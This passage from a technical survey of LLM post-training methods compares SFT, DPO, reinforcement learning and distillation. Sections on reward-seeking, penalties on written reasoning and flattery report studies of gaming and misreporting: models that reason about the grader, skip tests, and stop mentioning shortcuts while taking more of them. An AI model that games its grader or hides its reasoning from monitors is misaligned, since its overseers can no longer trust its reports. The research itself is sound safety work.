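*Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Moeini, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in this approach. First, the student also learns habits of phrasing and formatting not covered in the critique. Second, much of the advice goes unused because the teacher predicts only along the text the student wrote. After the faulty sum, a suggestion about how to do it differently has little effect on the prediction of the next token.

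For the first problem, they compare the teacher's predictions with and without the critique. Let $p_0$ be a token's probability without it and $p_1$ its probability with it. The token's score is the change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction:

$$d = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0} & \text{if } p_1 \ge p_0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{p_1-p_0}{p_0} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

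The student's target is its own distribution with each token's probability multiplied by $e^{\beta d}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Where the critique changes nothing, the target is the student's current distribution. In the school problem, if the critique raised the teacher's probability for 324 from 0.30 to 0.97, the score would be 0.96. The two correct multiplications before it would score near zero.

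Using the change in log-probability instead can score a wrong token above a correct one. For example, if feedback raises a correct token from 95% to 98% and a wrong one from 1% to 1.2%, the log-probability rises by 0.03 for the correct token and 0.18 for the wrong one. The fractional score gives the correct token 0.6 and the wrong one 0.002. In a synthetic task with many such cases, training on the log-probability change made the student prefer the wrong token.

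To use more of the advice, Moeini and colleagues also train the student on answers the teacher writes with the critique in its prompt. These answers continue past the correction, so the student learns what to do next. The combined method did better than SDPO on knowledge questions and agent tasks.

In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such second attempts in a method called DITTO. The model writes a draft, a judge returns a score and a critique, and the model tries again with the critique in its prompt. GRPO then trains the model on drafts and revisions together, and the finished model works without critiques. They tested DITTO on ten tasks that involve imitating people, such as playing a character or making the mistakes a pupil would make. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.533 before training, 0.678 after GRPO on scores alone, and 0.726 after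 DITTO.

Scores alone therefore produced three quarters of the total improvement. Critiques helped most on a test of imitating particular people (0.61 with critiques, 0.47 without) and on questions about characters' beliefs and choices. They slightly worsened results on literary role play (0.512 with, 0.541 without) and on simulating pupils' mistakes (0.56 with, 0.58 without). DITTO also generates a revision for every draft, and these extra attempts may explain part of its advantage. The case for critiques is stronger for judgements with many aspects than for tasks with a right answer and a reliable checker.

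### Learning from a weaker teacher

Imitating a weaker model normally makes a student worse, even if reinforcement learning has taught the weaker model something useful. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, and its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.3%. Ordinary distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%.

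Their method, Direct-OPD, transfers only what reinforcement learning changed in the teacher. Let $\pi_{T}$ be the weak model after that training and $\pi_{T_0}$ the same model before it. Each token in the student's rollout gets the reward

$$r_t = \log \pi_{T}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{T_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and a penalty of strength $\alpha$ keeps the student close to its own starting point $\pi_S$. The justification is the identity behind DPO: if the weak model's training reached its optimum, the change in its log-probabilities is a record of the reward it trained on. Over whole answers, the ideal result is

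$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_S(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{T}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{T_0}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

This has the same form as the DPO solution that explained delta learning. Suppose reinforcement learning raised the share of solutions in which the weak model checks its sums from 20% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by four. The student already checks its sums in 60% of solutions. Imitating the weak model would lower this to 50%, while Direct-OPD with $\alpha = 1$ would raise the student's odds from 1.5 to 6, a probability of 86%.

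In the experiment, Direct-OPD raised the 7-billion-parameter student from 56.7% to 63.1%. It also raised Qwen3-4B, which was already far better than the teacher, from 72.5% to 77.6%. The transfer took about four hours on eight GPUs. Feng and colleagues also counted the compute used to train the teacher, which the Qwen3 comparison does not include. Reinforcement learning for 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs for the small model and about 320 hours for the large one. Training the small model and transferring the change therefore used about half as much compute as training the large one directly, and gave better results. A developer with few labelled problems also has to decide how many to use on each model.

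*Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method separately, with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and three larger students. The table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks. The teacher scored 56.1%.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary distillation | 51.0% | 56.2% | 51.2% |
| Direct-OPD | 54.0% | 57.6% | 56.0% |
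| Waypoint-OPD | 56.1% | 59.2% | 57.9% |

These students were larger than the teacher but started out much worse at the task, so imitation also helped them a lot. Direct-OPD still beat imitation by 1.4 to 4.7 points in maths and 4.4 to 6.7 points in code.

Waypoint-OPD, in the last row, also uses a checkpoint from halfway through the teacher's training. A small overall change can hide a large early change that later training partly reversed. Waypoint-OPD therefore compares the changes from the two halves of training at each position and ignores the signal where they go in opposite directions. Its improvement over Direct-OPD suggests that some of the changes reinforcement learning makes to the teacher aren't worth passing on.

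In Direct-OPD, the student can keep raising its reward by drifting to text to which both versions of the teacher assign low probability, whereas ordinary distillation has a natural end point, when the student matches the teacher. The ratio of the two versions' probabilities means little on such text, much as a learned reward model's scores mean little on unfamiliar answers. In tests by Feng and colleagues, a higher reward didn't reliably go with better accuracy. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer worked better than training on 6,000 (48.8% against 45.6%), probably because the teacher's signal became unreliable later in the answer. The best penalty for drifting also differed from pair to pair.

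### Where a reward is still needed

Thinking Machines calls the distillation loss "unhackable" because a low loss always corresponds to behaviour that is likely under the teacher model. But the loss can't reveal errors that the teacher shares, and the student may also pick up the teacher's hidden traits. A verifier on the final answer can catch shared errors, so it is worth keeping one when it's available.

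Even a correct teacher can give unhelpful advice. It might favour setting up an equation that the student usually gets wrong, when the student would have succeeded with plain arithmetic. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) therefore weights each token the teacher proposes by how much it changes the student's expected reward. Measuring this change directly would mean sampling new continuations after each proposed token, which would use up much of the computation that the teacher's predictions save.

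A more practical obstacle is that models from different families may have different tokenisers, so their predictions may not refer to the same piece of text. *SimCT* (2026) gives the example of "happy", which one model might split into "hap" and "py" and another into "ha", "pp" and "y". If one model has a token for 324 and the other writes 3 and then 24, a comparison limited to shared tokens could lose the teacher's correction to that number in the school problem. *SimCT* compares the shortest stretches of text that both models can write in whole tokens. Across three pairs of models, its average relative improvement over copying the teacher's answers was 6%. Written critiques avoid the problem if the teacher that reads them is a copy of the student.

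No form of distillation can supply useful behaviour that no model has discovered and no person has written down. A student can still outscore its teacher. In Hou and colleagues' test, a 14-billion-parameter student beat its teacher on all seven benchmarks by combining the teacher's training with its own abilities. But a developer whose model is already the best available, and who has no reference solutions, has to search for new behaviour using a reward, possibly on a smaller model where the search takes less compute.

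## What else does each interface change besides the target behaviour?

Fine-tuning that corrects one fault often changes other behaviour. A model that learns better solutions from a teacher may also lose an older skill, or pick up a preference that never appears in the training text. The cause can be the interface, the source of the outputs, or a judge that rewards the wrong thing. Knowing the cause helps in choosing a fix, because better labels won't prevent a loss that comes from training on answers the model didn't generate.

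### Confidence without knowledge

SFT teaches a model the style of the example answers as well as their content, and the style is usually easier to learn. If 5,000 example answers share a confident tone, that tone appears 5,000 times in training, but each fact may appear only once. Suppose a teacher can correctly answer 95% of a set of obscure questions and a student can answer 40%. After training on the teacher's answers to other questions, the student can still answer only 40% of the set, but it may well sound equally confident on every question, so readers can't tell from its tone which answers are guesses.

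When SFT teaches a model to guess rather than admit ignorance, the cause is mostly the source of the example answers. If the examples expressed doubt wherever the student lacks the knowledge, SFT would teach it to hedge correctly. A verifier can also teach guessing if it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", because a guess then never lowers the score. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, a guess that is right with probability $p$ scores $2p-1$ on average, so admitting ignorance scores higher when $p$ is below one half.

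Sometimes the manner is what developers want to teach. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, from Google DeepMind, attributes the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models to SFT. Later training can erode this behaviour, as it can any other skill.

### Forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured how accuracy changed on the others, including mathematics and two safety tests. The answers for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter model, and a checker removed the wrong ones before training. The table shows the results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient, without GRPO's comparison within a group.

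| Model and training | Following instructions: gain | Loss elsewhere | General knowledge: gain | Loss elsewhere | Arithmetic puzzles: gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
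| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 11.9 | −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT improved instruction following more than GRPO did, which may explain part of its greater forgetting there. It can't explain the arithmetic results, where GRPO gained far more without any forgetting. In runs on the starting model's own correct answers, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the target score also stayed lower, even after ten passes through the data.

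To account for unequal gains, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, GRPO improved the new skill with almost no change on six benchmarks of existing skills, while SFT could not improve it without degrading old skills.

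GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could explain this. It trains on the model's own fresh outputs, and it pushes the model away from wrong ones. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues ran four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own fresh outputs | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Outputs from outside | SFT | SimPO, a preference loss similar to DPO |

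REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT, so the source of the outputs mattered and the use of wrong answers did not. The SimPO result also suggests that training on a stored set of preference pairs carries much the same risk of forgetting as SFT. Chen and colleagues tested another possible cause, the penalty that GRPO usually applies for drifting from the starting model. Removing the penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

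### Why the model's own outputs protect old skills

Shenfeld and colleagues found that one number, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted how much a model forgot:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ the model after it. The first measurements used a small network that could already classify pictures of clothing and then learned to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the network's weights was a much worse predictor of forgetting.

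A short calculation shows why a model's own outputs keep this kind of distance small. Let $P$ be the starting model's chance of answering a prompt correctly, and let $\pi_0^+$ be its distribution over correct answers only. For any policy $q$ that always answers correctly,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0^+) + \log\frac{1}{P}$$

The first term is zero only if $q$ keeps the model's correct answers in their original proportions. If the model is right 20% of the time, the smallest divergence is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. A policy that always writes the same human solution, which the model had given a probability of $10^{-30}$, has a divergence of 69. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the closest policy that is always correct. The theorem uses the divergence in the opposite direction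 from their forgetting formula, but on the digits task both directions predicted forgetting well (93% and 96%).

If forgetting depends on distance, SFT on suitable examples should cause little forgetting. On the digits task, SFT with the labels closest to the network's original behaviour preserved more of the old skill than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between new and old skills. Chen and colleagues also saw less forgetting when they used SFT on outputs from a reinforcement learning run. The SFT loss is the same in all these cases, so the interface isn't the main cause of forgetting.

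By the calculation above, correct answers sampled from the starting model come from exactly the closest policy, so training on them should cause little forgetting. Yet when Chen and colleagues trained models on such answers, the models forgot much more than with GRPO for a similar gain, probably because the high learning rate made them fit those particular samples rather than the distribution the samples came from. Chen and colleagues also found that the divergence did not always predict forgetting. The benefit of fresh outputs is therefore better established than the explanation for it.

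Their remedy was to sample new answers at the start of each pass through the data. SFT on these answers matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. This approach needs much less sampling machinery than full reinforcement learning, but it can't replace outside examples for behaviour the model can't produce on its own.

Both studies measured accuracy on other tasks, but reinforcement learning can still remove rare solutions to the kind of problem it trains on, as Wu and colleagues found. The forgetting experiments tested language models only up to 8 billion parameters, and neither group can fully explain why a larger shift on one task damages performance on another.

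### Flattery and length

Comparisons let raters express preferences that are hard to write down, including some that developers would rather leave out. Suppose a flattering answer wins 55% of comparisons against a plain one of equal quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the flattery is worth $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model, the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery by

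$$e^{0.20/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ that is about 7.4, so a model that flattered in 10% of its answers would flatter in 45% after training. At $\beta = 0.05$ it would flatter in 86%. A bias too small to notice in a sample of labels can therefore dominate the trained model's style. The calculation applies both to DPO and to training against a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, because both have the same optimum.

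The judge causes this bias, and the optimiser magnifies it. The interface can also contribute. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, flattering rewrites swayed model judges more often when the judges compared answers than when they scored them. But switching to scores doesn't remove the bias if the rater still gives flattering answers higher scores.

Length is harder to correct because longer answers are sometimes better, but DPO can overshoot on length as it did on headings. Length also affects DPO's loss directly, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 5 to the total for a 500-token answer but only 0.5 for a 50-token one. Tiny changes to the token probabilities of a long answer can therefore lower the loss a good deal, even if the judge ignored length.

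Balancing answer lengths in the data, as Olmo 3's developers did, is the simplest remedy. Developers who fit a reward model can instead estimate the effect of length separately. If $|y|$ is the length of an answer, they fit

$$\log\frac{p(y_1 \succ y_2)}{p(y_2 \succ y_1)} = r(y_1) - r(y_2) + c\,\big(|y_1|-|y_2|\big)$$

and then train the policy on $r$ alone. This also removes any real benefit of length that $r$ fails to capture. For flattery, pairs with the same content in two tones are more useful, because they show whether the judge responds to tone alone. They can also serve as training data if the plain version carries the "preferred" label. Neither remedy deals with likelihood displacement, which can occur even with perfect labels.

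### Learning what the grader wants

Reinforcement learning can exploit errors in a reward model or verifier, as the results on overoptimisation and faulty checkers showed. Often the model needs only a narrow habit to do this, such as skipping difficult tests. A broader risk is that the model learns to work out what its grader rewards and acts on that in every task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

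A model's written reasoning is an unreliable measure of this, because the model may act on beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the beliefs and watched the behaviour. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders favour a particular coding style, such as list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python), while the developer prefers for-loops. A second copy read the reverse. If $f$ is one style and $\neg f$ the other, the measure is

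$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G$ and $D$ stand for the preferences of the grader and the developer. For example, if the first copy used list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. Because the articles set the grader against another authority, a general wish to follow instructions can't produce such a gap.

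They applied this to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained capabilities without any safety training. The gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader conflicted with the user, the developer or a fictional EU regulation. When the conflict was between two of those three instead, the gap stayed comparatively flat and near zero. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more than the early one's on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test of honesty, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor, and in another it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

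The measure passed two checks on models with known tendencies. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to exploit its rewards raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points. Three other versions, each trained to please one authority, showed the largest gap for that authority on short programming tasks. The 33-point gap before training suggests that an ordinary released model can have a fairly large gap.

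The o3 result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers, and the effect did not appear. This was a small project done during a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in its training tasks, its abilities and other ways. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning with a verifier isn't sufficient by itself to produce the effect.

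### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Differences in the variety of training tasks could explain some of this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for how training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

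A simplified model shows the logic. Suppose an update changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage. If a share $q$ of attempts has some trait, and those attempts earn $\Delta$ more reward on average than the rest, then

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)\,\Delta$$

so the odds of the trait are multiplied by $e^{\Delta t}$ after training for a time $t$. Take a run with $\Delta t = 10$, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. In a single environment, a special trick that starts with odds of 1 to 100 ends at 220 to 1. Guessing what the grader wants, if it starts at 1 to 10,000, ends at 2.2 to 1, so the trick remains a hundred times as common. Now spread the same run over ten environments, each with its own trick. Each trick gets only a tenth of the training, so its odds rise by a factor of 2.7, to about 1 to 37. Guessing the grader's wishes helps in all ten, so it still ends at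 2.2 to 1 and is now far more common than any trick.

This leaves out competition between strategies and any transfer between environments. *Physics of RL* examines a more developed toy model with the same tendency, in which greater diversity can compensate for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking. The boundary is nearly a straight line on log-log axes. The same argument applies to honest problem-solving, which also works across environments, so diversity gives reward-seeking an advantage over honest problem-solving only where the grader accepts something the developer would not.

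Better grading removes that advantage but doesn't rule out reward-seeking. With a perfect grader, a model whose goal is to solve the task and one whose goal is the grader's approval would behave identically in training and earn the same reward. For the same reason, Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only change the model's beliefs about what earns reward. They recommend testing checkpoints during training, which can detect the problem but not correct it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes that developers steer any reward-seeking into a harmless form they choose in advance. This would limit the damage from a flawed grader without fixing the grader itself.

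### Penalties on written reasoning

Feedback on steps acts on what the model writes, so the model may stop mentioning a penalised behaviour without stopping the behaviour itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

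The drop in wording makes the change look larger than it was. If the solution features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a marked improvement while the model was cheating more often.

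Suppose a successful shortcut earns a reward of 1 and mentioning it subtracts $c$. The model then earns $1-c$ if it mentions the shortcut and still earns 1 if it doesn't, so the penalty never makes a silent shortcut less attractive, however large $c$ is. An honest attempt becomes the best choice only if something other than the model's own admission reveals the shortcut.

Even if a judge correctly identifies every shortcut the model admits, training on its feedback could teach the model to stop admitting them. The problem is therefore more where the feedback applies than how accurate the judge is. Ordinary step marks carry a similar risk if they penalise the model for writing that it is guessing.

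Hiding the model's reasoning from the judge seems to preserve it as evidence of shortcuts. In a comparable run where the judge could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This doesn't stop the shortcuts, so the solutions still need a better check. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The effect may vary between models, because some can control their written reasoning better than others. Cheng notes that Gemini models generally control theirs better than OpenAI's do.

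### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can pass on traits that appear nowhere in its answers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises experiments in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes acquired the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and giving answers such as "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning, and found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

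A calculation shows how this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Suppose the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$ to those weights, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that gives the resulting change in its outputs on the training text, $J\Delta$. If the student takes a small step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, its weights move in proportion to $J^\top J\Delta$. The part of that movement in the teacher's direction is

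$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

This is never negative, whatever the text is about. Training on any text where the two models' outputs differ therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, and the student may acquire the trait as well. If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs is no longer $J\Delta$ and training can move the student in any direction. The calculation doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt, unless the prompt acts much like a small change in the weights.

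The conditions for subliminal learning are still in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA's small add-ons. If that is right, full fine-tuning should prevent it. Results from OpenAI's models can't settle this because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Whatever the exact conditions, the trait passes to the student because of the model that produced the targets, so a better judge of individual answers wouldn't help. For example, filtering out every mention of cats can't remove a trait carried by lists of numbers. A teacher from another model family avoids the shared starting point, but the best teachers for on-policy distillation were often copies of the student after reinforcement learning. Such a copy could have become a reward-seeker during its own training. It therefore makes sense to test the teacher for unwanted traits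 before distillation and the student afterwards, on prompts unrelated to the training data.

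## Can interfaces be combined or switched during training?

Most public recipes use several interfaces in sequence, with each stage making up for a weakness in the one before it. There is reasonable evidence that the order matters, but much less that choosing the interface during training, based on measurements, works better than a well-tuned fixed sequence.

### From InstructGPT to merged specialists

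OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the basic pattern of training on example answers, then on comparisons. The model first learned to follow instructions by copying answers written by people. People then ranked several of its answers, a reward model learned from the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the model to earn higher rewards. The rankings were used to improve qualities that people can recognise more easily than demonstrate.

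Tülu 3 (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, used SFT, then DPO on preference data, then reinforcement learning with verifiers. The last stage trains the model to solve reliably what it previously solved only occasionally. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes this sequence, with DPO optional, as typical for reasoning models. SFT comes first partly because a verifier can't reward an answer that it can't parse. In *ACLArena* (2026), search agents that skipped SFT before reinforcement learning produced fewer outputs in a valid format and had more outputs cut off by the length limit.

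DeepSeek trained a large model, DeepSeek-R1 (2025), by reinforcement learning, then trained smaller models to copy its solutions, so the smaller models did not have to discover good solutions themselves.

Training one model on mathematics, code and conversation in turn can weaken the skills it learned earlier. Several recipes from 2026 address this by training a specialist for each domain from a shared starting model, then merging the specialists through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student answers each prompt itself, and the specialist for that domain supplies the token targets. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers, and MiMo-V2-Flash can mix the teachers' signal with outcome rewards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two experts, one in reasoning and agentic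 tasks and the other in helpfulness, safety and conversation.

*Motif 3* (2026) merges seven specialists and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) merges twelve, both without using verifier rewards during the merger. The Solar report argues that adding these rewards would be largely redundant because the specialists already learned from them. This assumes that the specialists have absorbed most of what the rewards could teach.

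A training recipe can also return to an earlier interface. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a model trained with distillation, DPO and two rounds of reinforcement learning, then two short stages of SFT on targeted data, and finally more reinforcement learning. Its developers went back to SFT for cases where they found it more efficient.

### When specialists are hard to merge

Merging specialists can be easy. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned training on the teachers' own answers matches multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and that combining the models' weights recovers most of the gains. But *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such results come from specialists that stayed close to their starting model. The six specialists in that paper had each gone through large-scale SFT and then reinforcement learning, and had drifted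 much further. The table gives averages over the six domains.

| Method | Average score | Share of specialists' gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| SFT on specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Plain multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| Best method of merging weights | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Best earlier multi-teacher method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| New method | 73.57 | 97.0% |
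| Specialists, each in its own domain | 73.67 | 100% |

The new method starts from the average of all the models' weights. This average is a poor final model, but its predictions overlap more with the specialists', so their corrections are easier to learn from. Training then focuses on prompts that a specialist solves and the averaged model doesn't. A frozen copy of the averaged model acts as an extra teacher to limit drift.

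Each specialist also gets equal weight in the loss. Plain distillation averages the loss over all tokens, so a typical 5,500-token answer on general reasoning counts five times as much as a typical 1,100-token answer on perception. In the experiment, plain distillation lowered the starting model's score on agentic business tasks from 72.9 to 69.3.

After the main merger, Liang and colleagues measured which skills lagged and ran ten more updates aimed at them. General reasoning rose from 76.8 to 78.9, but domain reasoning fell from 69.7 to 68.8. All these differences are small, since the specialists were only 3.6 points ahead of the starting model on average. Most of the benchmarks are internal to the company, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

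### Order and losses at handover

Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 for 1,000 steps, starting from either the SFT model or the DPO model. The DPO model gave the better result, though it had also had more training. This supports including a preference stage before training with the verifier, but it doesn't show that DPO would have been less useful afterwards.

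The preference stage also had a drawback. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 wrongly agreed with users. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's raised the rate more than using pairs labelled by a GPT judge. So a later stage may not remove a fault that an earlier one introduced, especially if its reward doesn't measure that fault.

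Putting SFT after reinforcement learning usually works badly. *SRFT* (2025) compared the two orders and found worse results on every benchmark when SFT came second. The variety of the model's outputs also stopped changing after about 90 steps of SFT, which the paper interprets as a reduced capacity to learn. SFT on answers the model didn't write can also cause forgetting. The developers of Limite 1B may have limited this by keeping their late SFT stages short and averaging checkpoints.

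Running several SFT stages in a row can be even worse. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) trained two models from the DeepSeek-R1 family on several tasks. SFT on one task after another lowered their average scores by 7.5 and 8.3 points, while SFT on the same tasks mixed together raised them by 1.8 and 5.2. Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks raised them by 4.1 and 5.9. The loss under SFT came mainly from training on the tasks in sequence, so mixing the data is the obvious first thing to try.

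Even when SFT comes before reinforcement learning, as usual, the best SFT model isn't always the best starting point. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* warns that high SFT scores can be a misleading guide to results after reinforcement learning. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), performance on unfamiliar problems peaked early in SFT and then declined, while performance on familiar ones kept rising. Reinforcement learning could restore some of the lost ability, but not if SFT had gone on too long. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore recommends judging a checkpoint by how well it can perform after further training. A practical way to do this is to save several SFT checkpoints, run a short stage of reinforcement learning from each, and compare the results.

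### Spending scarce examples on the teacher

The best order may also depend on which model gets the problems whose answers a verifier can grade. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward-density principle, under which developers should first use a sparse reward, with one number per answer, to train a strong model that can explore. They should then use dense token targets to transfer what it learned to the small model they want to deploy.

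The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B as the small student model and a public set of maths problems as the checked examples. The full method trains an 8-billion-parameter teacher with GRPO. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions, first on the teacher's answers as a warm-up and then on its own answers. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

| Training of the 1.7B student | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
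|---|---|---|
| GRPO directly on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| The same with about four times the computation | 76.1% | 20.1% |
| Full method, teacher trained by GRPO | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| Without the warm-up | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| SFT on the teacher's answers only | 76.0% | 22.4% |
| Full method, teacher trained by SFT instead | 76.9% | 22.1% |
| Full method, teacher not trained further | 71.5% | 15.0% |
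| Full method, 1.7B teacher trained by GRPO | 76.5% | 20.6% |

Skipping the teacher's reinforcement learning caused the largest loss. A student taught by a bigger model with no further training did worse than one trained directly with GRPO. The ranking was the same when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model taught an 8-billion-parameter one. On MATH-500, the student scored 55.4% with the teacher that had no further training, 59.8% with direct GRPO and 62.1% with the trained teacher. On the programming test HumanEval, with Qwen2.5 models, the corresponding scores were 87.5%, 87.9% and 91.2%.

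In the last row of the table, the teacher was the same size as the student, and the dense signal improved the MATH-500 score by only 0.6 points over direct GRPO, which is within the margin of error. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the larger model's ability to learn more from the same examples, rather than from the density of the signal. Distillation is still needed to pass what the larger model learned to the student. But a larger teacher isn't always better, since one with 14 billion parameters gave 78.6%.

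Sang and colleagues also tested whether to train the student on a reward after distillation. They used half the examples to train and distil the teacher, which brought the student to 75.4%. GRPO on the unused half then raised this to 78.5%, while the same number of updates on the half already used gave only 75.7%. Direct GRPO on the student with all the examples reached 75.9%, so distillation evidently made the student better able to learn from a reward. Using all the examples for the teacher was slightly better still, at 79.3%.

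The teacher-first route used about four times the computation of direct GRPO. But giving the student that much computation hardly helped, so the difference in computation doesn't explain the gain. The method suits a developer who has enough computation but too few checked problems. Feng and colleagues recommend the opposite direction, training a small model by reinforcement learning and transferring the change to a larger one. They were trying to save computation, so the two recommendations don't conflict.

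### Three ways to combine interfaces

The simplest combination is a fixed sequence, like the recipes above. The developer decides in advance when each stage ends, and can test and repair the model between stages.

A second option is to use two interfaces at once and add their losses:

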